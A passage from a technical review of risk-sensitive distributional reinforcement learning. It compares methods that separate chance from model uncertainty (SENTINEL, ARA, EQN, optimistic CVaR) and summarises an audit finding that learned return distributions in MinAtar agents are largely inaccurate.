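Separating the estimates does not settle how an agent should treat what it does not know. Suppose the unfamiliar action in the example always returns 7 or always returns 1, and the agent considers both equally likely. This gives the mean of 4 and the standard deviation of 3 in the table. Over 100 choices, the agent would earn 450 points by always taking the sure return. If it tries the unfamiliar action once and then keeps choosing the better of the two, it earns 573 on average.

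If the 1 were −1,000 instead, the agent would lose more from one bad trial than it could gain from a good one. Yet the action's score would still be 7, because the belief's mean would drop to −496.5 while its standard deviation would rise to 503.5. For two equally likely values, the mean plus one standard deviation always equals the higher value, so the rule that worked so well in the table ignores how bad the lower value is.

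Trying the action is worthwhile if a bad first result loses less than about 245 points and the agent can continue afterwards. If a bad result ended the run, trying the action would earn only 350 points on average, even if the failure lost no points. Epistemic uncertainty is thus a reason to try an action when the agent can recover from a bad result and a reason to avoid it otherwise, but the agent cannot determine which case applies from the size of the uncertainty.

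SENTINEL, the agent of Eriksson and colleagues, is cautious about both kinds of uncertainty. It trains four C51 networks, each on a random third of the data. To score an action, it calculates the CVaR of each network's return distribution and then takes the CVaR of those four values. The additive version averages the four values instead.

The two levers show the difference at a CVaR level of 25%. For the left lever, all four networks predict 0 or 10 with even odds, so each gives a CVaR of 0. For the right lever, suppose two networks always predict 0 and two always predict 10. Averaging the four CVaRs gives the right lever a score of 5, which doesn't show that the networks disagree. The composite score is 0, the same as for the left lever. An agent that avoids bad outcomes from any cause may want that result. But the composite score again merges the two uncertainties, so an agent that used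 it to explore would have no reason to prefer the right lever, the one it could learn from.

The main test was a simulated five-lane highway with ten other vehicles. A crash ended the episode, and the reward penalised unsafe driving. These are averages over 20 runs:

| Agent | Return | 25% CVaR of the return | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA-DQN | 24.5 | 16.9 | 1,061 |
| SENTINEL, risk-neutral | 26.6 | 20.9 | 617 |
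| SENTINEL, additive | 26.8 | 21.5 | 646 |
| SENTINEL, composite | 27.4 | 24.2 | 341 |

Penalising only the uncertainty due to chance, as the additive version does, did not clearly change the number of crashes. Also penalising disagreement between the networks nearly halved it. No version penalised disagreement alone, so the improvement may depend on penalising both. UA-DQN, which treats epistemic uncertainty as a reason to explore, crashed about three times as often as the composite version, although the two agents differ in other ways too.

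SENTINEL has no exploration bonus either and always takes the action with the highest composite value. On a highway this may do little harm, since the other cars keep creating new situations whatever the agent does. In a task like deep sea, where the agent must cross many unrewarding states to reach a reward, the same caution could stop it from learning.

*Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2021) presents ARA, a method that makes the agent more cautious in less familiar states. ARA measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of another that has fixed random weights. The prediction error shrinks in states the agent visits often. ARA divides this error by its running average to get u and sets the CVaR level to e^(−u). The level is 0.37 when the error is average,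 0.90 when it is a tenth of the average, and 0.05 when it is three times the average.

Because u depends on the state and not on the action, ARA does not treat unfamiliar actions differently from familiar ones. In an unfamiliar state, it gives more weight to the lower tail of every action's return distribution, but the learned tails are least reliable in such states.

Schubert and colleagues first used a grid with lava and wind to argue against a fixed CVaR level. They tried different levels on an agent prepared for light south wind and recorded how often it fell into the lava when the wind changed.

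| Wind | Best level | Failures at the best level | Average failures | Failures at the worst level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong south | 0.5 | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Light north | 0.1 | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| Light east | 0.9 | 34% | 44% | 49% |

They conclude that the right level is hard to guess. But they ran only 100 episodes at each level, and chance alone would produce gaps at least this large between the best and worst of ten equally good levels.

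Their experiments with simulated walking robots are more convincing. The researchers changed friction and body mass by up to 20% in every episode. The best fixed risk level they tested was 0.25 for a four-legged robot but 0.75 for a hopping one. ARA earned at least 14% more reward than every rival on the four-legged robot. On the hopper, it roughly matched the best fixed level and learned three times as fast as a risk-neutral agent. Across their tests, it reduced failures by up to a factor of seven compared with fixed levels. The researchers acknowledge that conservative choices conflict with exploration and regard safe exploration methods as a complement to ARA.

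### Optimism towards a risk-averse goal

An agent can also be optimistic about what it does not know while pursuing a cautious goal. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for quickly finding a policy with a high CVaR. For each action, the agent takes the learned return distribution and moves a probability of c/√n from the lowest returns to the highest possible return, where n is the number of times it has tried the action. It then chooses the action with the highest CVaR under this altered distribution.

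Suppose c = 1, the CVaR level is 25%, returns lie between 0 and 10, and a well-known alternative always gives 4. Half of the left lever's pulls have paid:

| Pulls of the left lever | Probability moved from 0 to 10 | Optimistic chance of 0 | Optimistic 25% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

After eight pulls, the agent still slightly prefers the lever to the guaranteed 4 points. By sixteen, it prefers the 4 points, even though the lever pays 5 on average. If the lever always paid 5, its CVaR would remain at least 5, so the agent would keep choosing it.

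The altered distribution mixes the two uncertainties, and Kanazawa and colleagues list this approach among those that leave them entangled. But the amount of probability moved depends only on the count, so randomness in the returns cannot inflate it, and the designer sets c and the CVaR level independently. The agent therefore avoids the collapse into c − λ without training an ensemble. For tasks with too many states to count, it estimates the count n from a model of how common each state and action has been.

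Keramati and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the estimates still converge with the alteration and, if c is large enough, the estimated CVaR is very likely to be at least as high as the true one at every risk level at once. They did not prove either result for an agent that is still improving its policy. Their method looks for a policy that depends only on the current state, and such a policy may not achieve the best possible CVaR.

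They tested the agent on a machine-replacement task, a simulator of HIV treatment and a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The original version of the diabetes simulator has approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as a substitute for certain pre-clinical trials. The optimistic agent generally learned faster than agents that pursued the same CVaR goal with ε-greedy exploration. In the diabetes task, the researchers tuned both methods on one simulated patient and counted dangerous episodes during learning for three others:

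| Patient | ε-greedy | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Optimism about the unknown led to fewer bad episodes because the agent found a good policy sooner. Keramati and colleagues intend the method for outcomes that are undesirable but not catastrophic. Finding a safe policy sooner does not help if even one bad outcome is unacceptable.

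Later work added guarantees on how quickly such an agent learns. Liang and Luo (2022), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, replace CVaR with the entropic risk measure

(1/β) · log E[exp(βZ)]

where Z is the return. For small β this is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a negative β makes the agent risk-averse. Unlike CVaR, this measure is consistent over time. The two algorithms apply optimism to whole return distributions, and their regret is the total shortfall in the risk measure over all episodes.

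The regret bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as it does for agents that maximise the mean. But it also contains a factor that grows exponentially with x, the absolute value of β times the number of steps in an episode. Relative to the risk-neutral case, this factor is (eˣ − 1)/x, which is 1.7 for x = 1, 29 for x = 5 and about 2,200 for x = 10. Liang and Luo prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable for risk-seeking agents. Their algorithms use tables, and the guarantee limits total regret but not the number of harmful episodes.

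### Different rules for training and use

Kanazawa and colleagues point out that an agent gains by seeking out high epistemic uncertainty during training. After deployment, high uncertainty should trigger a warning, because the agent has not experienced the situation and its next action may be wrong. Their agent, UA-DDPG, trains several critics that each predict a return distribution. It explores with actions that maximise the critics' disagreement, while the policy it learns can maximise a risk-sensitive average of their quantiles. All the critics share one Bellman target, so their predictions, like those of UA-DQN's two networks, can agree for a familiar action even when it leads to an unfamiliar state.

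The agent in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, EQN, applies the same division to a truck that has to cross an intersection with a blocked view. It consists of ten IQN networks with random prior functions. During training, the agent picks one network at random for each episode and follows it, so disagreement leads to exploration. Once trained, it calculates two quantities for the action with the highest mean:

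- the variance across quantiles, after averaging each quantile over the networks
- the variance across networks, after averaging each network's quantiles

EQN computes two uncertainty estimates, each with its own limit. The first is the aleatoric variance of Clements and colleagues. The second measures only uncertainty about the mean, so it leaves out uncertainty about the shape of the distribution. If either estimate exceeds its limit, a backup policy takes over and stops the truck before the intersection, provided there is still room to brake.

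The test used dense traffic in which the other cars did not brake for the truck. These are averages over five training runs, each with 1,000 test episodes:

| Agent | Limit on chance (standard deviation) | Limit on disagreement (standard deviation) | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | None | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| EQN | None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN | 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
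| EQN | 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

The last three rows give direct evidence for keeping two estimates. With a limit of 1.5 on chance, some collisions remained. Tightening that limit eliminated them but made the average crossing 24 seconds longer. Keeping the limit at 1.5 and adding a limit on disagreement also eliminated them, and lengthened the average crossing by less than 2 seconds. The researchers suspect that some situations that lead to collisions were rare in training, so the networks still disagreed about them.

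They also tested the truck with cars that drove at up to 25 metres per second, although no car in training had exceeded 15. Without a limit on disagreement, collisions increased with the cars' speed. A strict limit prevented this increase, but the truck more often ran out of time while waiting.

The designer can change these limits after training, but changing a CVaR level then is less safe, because the agent values a route as if it would later take a gamble that it now refuses, as UA-DQN does with the corridor. In an example from *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, switching a risk-neutral agent to a low CVaR level leaves it with a return of 0 instead of a certain 1. Training with the right level avoids this. In sparse traffic, training an IQN agent at a level of 0.5 reduced collisions from 10.8% to 0.1% and lengthened the average crossing from 15.8 to 24 seconds. The limits are useful only if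 the designer has a safe backup policy.

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, describes a more recent system with a stronger backup. It controls local electricity grids with solar panels, batteries and diesel generators. To separate the uncertainties, it averages the return distributions from several networks or dropout masks quantile by quantile, much as Clements and colleagues do. The aleatoric part describes ordinary operating risk, such as fluctuating demand, solar output and prices. During training, the epistemic part encourages the agent to explore new conditions. In operation, the same estimate signals anomalies such as storm damage or a cyberattack. When it exceeds a threshold, a slower and more conservative controller takes over and calculates its decision from a physical model of the grid, so the system does not rely on the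 learned network where that network is least reliable.

### Caution in the right places

Too much caution about the unknown can also hinder learning. Some agents have a safety critic, a second network that predicts future harm separately from reward. These critics often underestimate harm when it is rare, so conservative versions bias their predictions upwards. But if the bias applies everywhere, dangerous and harmless actions look increasingly alike, and the agent learns little about which to avoid.

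Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, vary the strength of the bias. Their uncertain safety critic gives each stored transition the weight

log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above average

where u is an epistemic estimate of how strongly that transition could still change the critic. The bias is small wherever the critic is well trained and largest where it is uncertain and expects harm. Unlike a plain exploration bonus, this weight distinguishes an unfamiliar action that looks dangerous from one that looks harmless.

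The researchers compared three kinds of safety critic on six simulated robot tasks. Each cell shows the average reward, followed by the average cost:

| Task | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
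| CarButton2 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Bethell and colleagues report that their uncertain critic reduces safety violations by about 40%. On CarButton1, that figure is relative to an agent with no safety critic, and the two older critics reduced cost by about as much. Across the six tasks, the differences in cost between the three critics are mostly small compared with the variation in the results. The gain in reward is clearer, with the uncertain critic coming first in four tasks.

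The method also tries to reduce the critic's uncertainty directly. After each update, it selects the most uncertain transitions and estimates their costs from similar ones with low uncertainty. Without this step, the average cost was higher in all six tasks. But the step adds no real experience, so it can cause the critic to underestimate the cost of a dangerous action that closely resembles safe ones.

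## Whether the learned risk estimates match the environment

A risk penalty can only be as accurate as the return distributions it is calculated from. Most of the experiments described so far counted crashes, falls or points and did not check the distributions. Prasad (2026), in *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, checked the return distributions of 33 trained agents by replaying the same situations thousands of times.

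### When two actions trade off risk

In each state, the audit compares the two actions with the highest mean returns. If one of them is at least as good at every quantile, CVaR never favours the other, whatever the level. CVaR and the mean can disagree only if the distributions cross, so that one action has milder bad outcomes and the other has better good ones. Prasad measures this with the excess Wasserstein gap:

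excess gap = average gap between matching quantiles − gap between the means

Here are two examples with four quantiles per action:

| Action A | Action B | Average quantile gap | Gap between means | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 6, 7, 10 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

In the first row, B is better than A at every quantile, so there is no trade-off. In the second row, B has a higher mean than A (6 versus 4) but a lower 25% CVaR (1 versus 4). B falls short of A by 3 points at one quantile in four, which averages to 0.75 across all quantiles, and the excess gap is twice that, or 1.5. Prasad calls a positive learned gap a risk claim.

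The measure suits CVaR better than variance penalties, which can lead an agent to reject an action that is at least as good as the alternative at every quantile. In that case, the excess gap between the two actions is 0.

### Restarting the game

Prasad trained 15 QR-DQN agents, nine C51 agents and nine IQN agents on the MinAtar versions of Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. To audit each agent, Prasad collected 2,000 different states from play, ranked them by learned excess gap, and tested 49 from across the ranking, 14 of them from the top 2%.

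The program saved complete copies of the game at up to 16 visits to each state, because the same screen can correspond to different internal states. To test an action, it restarted the game from one of these copies, forced the action and let the agent play greedily until the game ended or 1,000 steps had passed. It did this 2,000 times per action. The resulting returns vary only because of chance in the game, such as random enemies and the 10% probability that the game repeats the previous action.

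Two statistical tests compare these returns with the agent's predictions:

- The audit confirms a claim if the measured excess gap is larger than noise would produce. To estimate the noise, it splits the returns of a single action into random halves and calculates the excess gap between them.
- The audit refutes a claim if the learned gap exceeds the 97.5th percentile of the gaps obtained by resampling the measured returns.

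A correction for multiple testing keeps the expected share of false discoveries at 10%. Many claims are neither confirmed nor refuted, because a small claim is hard to prove wrong. Confirmation shows only that a trade-off exists, and the network may still be wrong about its size or even about which action is safer.

Prasad's first two attempts gave convincing but wrong answers. In the first, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so every restart from a copy played out the same way. This made all the learned risk appear false in the audit. The error became apparent because a game with random enemies had become perfectly predictable. The final version gives every restart a new random seed.

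The second attempt used only 200 restarts per action and a fixed threshold of 0.05 points. Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so their measured excess gap is positive even when the true gap is 0. In one Breakout state with highly variable returns, this noise averaged about 0.07 points and exceeded 0.22 points in one comparison out of 20. The audit counted two thirds of the claims as confirmed, but all of those confirmations were due to noise. With 2,000 restarts and a separate noise estimate for each state, the audit could typically detect real gaps above about 0.07 points.

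### What the audit found

| Agent | Result | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Refuted, top 2% | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| | Refuted, other states | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| | Correlation with measured gap | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| C51 | Refuted, top 2% | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| | Refuted, other states | 10% | 16% | 5% |
| | Correlation with measured gap | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| IQN | Refuted, top 2% | 64% | 79% | 40% |
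| | Refuted, other states | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| | Correlation with measured gap | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.08 |

After correction, the audit confirmed none of the claims in the 1,617 states. Hidden internal states do not seem to explain the failures. In Breakout states where the saved copies gave similar average returns, the audit still refuted 80% of QR-DQN's top claims.

The clearest failures are Breakout states in which the agent can no longer reach the ball. All 2,000 futures gave the same return, yet QR-DQN predicted wide, crossing distributions with excess gaps of up to 0.44 points. A fifth of its top Breakout predictions came from such states.

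An agent's largest claims are the easiest to refute, so a higher refutation rate among them doesn't by itself show that they are less reliable. Suppose the real gaps never exceed 0.1, and an agent's learned gaps are 0.4 in two states and 0.02 in eight others. The test refutes both large claims and none of the small ones, regardless of which states have which learned gaps.

Prasad therefore shuffled each QR-DQN agent's learned gaps among its audited states and repeated the test 1,000 times. The audit refuted 81% of the shuffled top claims on average, compared with 79% of the real ones, so the agents matched large claims to the right states about as well as chance would. Prasad writes in a heading that confidence "anti-correlates" with truth, but the correlations are so close to zero that they show no relationship.

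Shuffling has its own limitation. If a game contains almost no real trade-offs, even a good ranking would look random because there are no right states to match. Prasad accepts that such trade-offs may be rare in these games. If so, the agents' error was to predict large trade-offs at all.

### A corridor with known risks

An audit might fail to confirm any risk estimates because its method can't confirm even correct ones. To rule this out, Prasad built a ten-step corridor in which the agent chooses at each step between a certain 0.5 points and a gamble that pays 0.5 plus or minus g with equal probability. The value of g varies from 0 to 2 along the corridor, and the agent can see all the values. Both choices have the same mean payoff, so they differ only in risk when g is above 0.

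The same audit of three QR-DQN agents confirmed 143 of 147 claims (97%), and the four exceptions were states with g = 0. The learned and measured gaps had a correlation of 0.92. In a second version, with gambles between 0.05 and 0.4 points, the audit confirmed at least 96% of the real trade-offs at every size, and the correlation was 0.89. The agents ranked the gaps well but underestimated them, predicting 0.165 points on average against a measured 0.350.

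These results show that the audit can detect trade-offs and that QR-DQN can learn risk from Bellman targets. They also make it unlikely that the audit missed trade-offs in MinAtar just because they were small. But the corridor is a much easier task, because it is short and the agent can see the size of each gamble. The control doesn't show whether QR-DQN would detect a real trade-off that depended on where an enemy might appear 50 steps later.

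### Choosing the safer action

An agent with the wrong excess gap could still pick the right action. Prasad tested this in top-ranked states where one action had a reliably higher measured CVaR, and compared two ways of choosing: by the agent's learned CVaR or by its learned mean. The table shows how often each picked the safer action at the 10% level:

| Agent | Choosing by | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
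|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | CVaR | 81% | 34% | 52% |
| | Mean | 44% | 63% | 48% |
| C51 | CVaR | 65% | 28% | 36% |
| | Mean | 71% | 56% | 57% |
| IQN | CVaR | 79% | 51% | 47% |
| | Mean | 42% | 49% | 73% |

In Breakout, QR-DQN's CVaR estimates were a useful guide. On average, following them gave a CVaR 0.20 points below that of the best choice, while following the mean gave one 1.36 points below. In Seaquest, the CVaR estimates did worse than chance, and following them led to a shortfall of 0.65 points, compared with 0.30 for the mean. Prasad found no rule a designer could use to predict which case applies.

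These percentages are based on only 27 to 35 states per game for QR-DQN and 14 to 18 for C51. The Seaquest result is much clearer at the 25% level (p = 0.0008) than at the 10% level (p = 0.045), where it is only just significant.

The Breakout result also complicates Prasad's conclusion that the learned distributions are uninformative. The audit refuted 84% of QR-DQN's top claims in that game, but the lower tails still helped identify the safer action. This is possible because CVaR depends on a distribution's location as well as its shape, while the excess gap measures only whether and how much two distributions cross.

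### Attempts at repair

Prasad tried to improve QR-DQN by training it for caution and by averaging several networks. The cautious agent used its 25% CVaR both to choose actions and to calculate its targets. The ensemble had five networks with different starting weights, which shared their experience but had separate targets. The audit used the average of their quantiles. Each version had three runs per game:

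| Version | Top claims refuted: Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix | Claims confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CVaR | 98% | 95% | 88% | 0 |
| One ensemble member | 95% | 100% | 95% | 0 |
| Average of five members | 81% | 98% | 57% | 8, all in Breakout |

Training on CVaR did not help. Averaging across networks helped in two games, as expected if their errors partly differ, but most of the top claims were still false.

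Prasad also tried recalibration, which fits a rising curve from learned to measured gaps on some states and applies it to others. In the corridor, the corrected estimates still identified at least 98% of the real trade-offs. In MinAtar, the share of refuted top claims fell from 65–82% to 11–37%, but only because the correction shrank the claims to 12–22% of their original size. Prasad takes this as evidence that the estimates contain no information to recover. However, if the games have almost no real trade-offs, shrinking every claim towards zero is the right correction, and even an informative network would have had almost none to identify.

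Another experiment trained the networks directly on the measured returns. The average distance between their predicted distributions and the true ones fell from 2.11 to 0.45 points in the states used for this training and from 2.13 to 1.12 in other states. The networks can therefore represent the distributions much better than they did before. But in the other states the audit refuted 33% of claims after this training, up from 25% before, so more accurate distributions did not make the estimated differences between actions more accurate.

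### Where the false spread comes from

The three algorithms represent distributions differently, but they all train a network on Bellman targets that shift as the policy changes. Prasad considers these shifting targets the likely source of the false risk estimates. A real risk in the game should appear in the estimates of every agent trained on it, but agents trained with other random seeds reproduced only about 4% of the size of a typical top risk estimate.

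More training also did not reduce the false claims. In Breakout, the audit refuted 81% of top claims after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, while the average score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. The average top claim grew from 0.135 to 0.181 points. Ordinary estimation error should shrink as data accumulate, but waiting for the agent's distributions to settle would not have helped, at least over this period.

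Changing targets cannot be the whole explanation, because the corridor agents learned from them too and did well. The length of the games or the difficulty of generalising between screens may also matter. One way to find out would be to freeze a trained agent's policy, continue training its return distributions and see whether the false gaps disappear.

Quantile learning can go wrong even with a fixed policy and a separate table entry for every state. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved that the estimates converge under these conditions, but generally not to the true distribution. In their example, an agent moves at random between a state with a reward of 2 and a state with a reward of −1, with γ = 0.9. With two quantiles per state, the upper estimate θ for the first state ends up as its own target:

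θ = 2 + 0.9θ, so θ = 20

The learned distribution gives a return of 20 a probability of one half, but the true probability is zero because the agent would have to stay in the first state forever. With 100 quantiles, one estimate is still 20, but the distribution as a whole is very close to the true one.

Rowland and colleagues also proved a limit on the error, measured as the average gap between the learned and true quantiles:

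error ≤ (highest possible return − lowest possible return) / (2N(1 − γ))

where N is the number of quantiles. The limit shrinks as N grows, but it can be very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the audit's settings of 51 quantiles and γ = 0.99, it is 98 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

This theory gives a reason to distrust learned quantiles, but it does not explain the errors in Breakout states with only one possible return. Identical quantiles represent such a return exactly, and the update leaves them unchanged once they are correct. C51's estimates were also wrong, although C51 does not learn quantiles. The problem described by the theory therefore seems to differ from the one found in the audit.

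Neither problem has to hurt an agent's average score. Across the 33 MinAtar runs, the score had almost no correlation with the share of top claims refuted (−0.07). *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) explains how quantiles can help an agent estimate the mean even if they don't describe the distribution exactly. In a chain task from *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026), one training objective could make the return distribution collapse while its mean stayed comparable to that of more accurate methods.

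### Other checks on learned distributions

No independent group appears to have repeated the audit yet, but results from a study of simulated robots are consistent with it. In *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Haußmann and Kandemir (2026) froze trained agents and compared their predicted return distributions with the actual returns. They shifted the distributions to have the same mean, measured the Wasserstein distance between them and divided it by the standard deviation of the actual returns. A prediction with the right mean but no spread has an error of 1 on this measure.

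| Robot | IQN | Haußmann and Kandemir's method |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| Walker2d | 3.99 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 10.36 | 2.25 |
| Ant | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For two of the four robots, IQN's predicted distribution was much worse than predicting no spread. The ratio can exaggerate errors when the actual returns barely vary, but that is also when a false spread is most misleading. The new method, which learns a smooth density instead of a fixed set of values, was more accurate than IQN on all four robots, with similar rewards.

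The density also helps with rare events. Haußmann and Kandemir tested a chain with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, using 128 values per distribution. Their method estimated that chance to within a factor of 1.2, while methods that weight the 128 values equally were off by a factor of more than 100. The method does worse when only a few exact returns are possible, as in a game with fixed rewards.

Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, checked prediction intervals instead. In two small simulated tasks, 90% intervals taken directly from learned quantiles contained the return less than 90% of the time. They corrected the intervals with conformal inference, the method that calibrates CEQR-DQN. Their data never contained a complete return, so they calibrated against the sum of k observed rewards and a discounted draw from the learned distribution, which stood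 in for all later rewards. The corrected intervals contained the return close to 90% of the time.

The correction still depends on the learned distribution. Its guaranteed coverage can fall below the target by an amount that grows with the distribution's error and is proportional to √(γᵏ), where k is the number of observed rewards. Using five observed rewards reduces the square-root factor by 43% at the γ of 0.8 used in the two tasks, but by only 2.5% at the 0.99 used in the audit. In the version that Gan and colleagues tested, the interval has the same width in every state, so it can reach 90% coverage overall without helping an agent tell a risky state from a safe one.

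Other recent work addresses related problems. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) corrects predictions of the mean return, not the spread of returns. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses theoretically how much learned quantiles vary between datasets.

### What the audit did not test

Prasad did not audit UA-DQN, so its covariance estimate of aleatoric uncertainty remains unchecked in these games. The five-network average is the closest test, because Clements and colleagues also start from averaged quantiles when they define aleatoric variance. Its partial success suggests that comparing networks removes some false spread. But UA-DQN's two networks share their targets, so the method would still count false spread in those targets as aleatoric uncertainty. The Breakout states with only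 one possible return would make a simple test, because the correct aleatoric variance there is zero.

The audit also leaves open whether epistemic estimates are good enough for exploration. It tested whether disagreement between agents trained with different seeds could identify which of the largest claims were false, and the result was no better than chance. But almost all of those claims were false, so there were few true ones to distinguish them from, and an estimate that fails this test might still direct an agent to actions it has rarely tried. The calibrated agent of Stutts and colleagues and the intervals of Gan and colleagues have not been audited either.

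The only evidence from full-size Atari games comes from two pretrained QR-DQN agents, each trained on 10 million frames. In Breakout, the audit refuted all 14 of the top claims, which averaged 0.184 points against an average measured gap of zero. In Seaquest, it refuted only two of 14, because most claims were too small to test. Neither agent had trained with random action repeats, so these could not have caused the spread in their predictions. Prasad tried to train new agents with a 25% chance of repeated actions, but they did not reach competitive scores on the available hardware, and the audit leaves them out.
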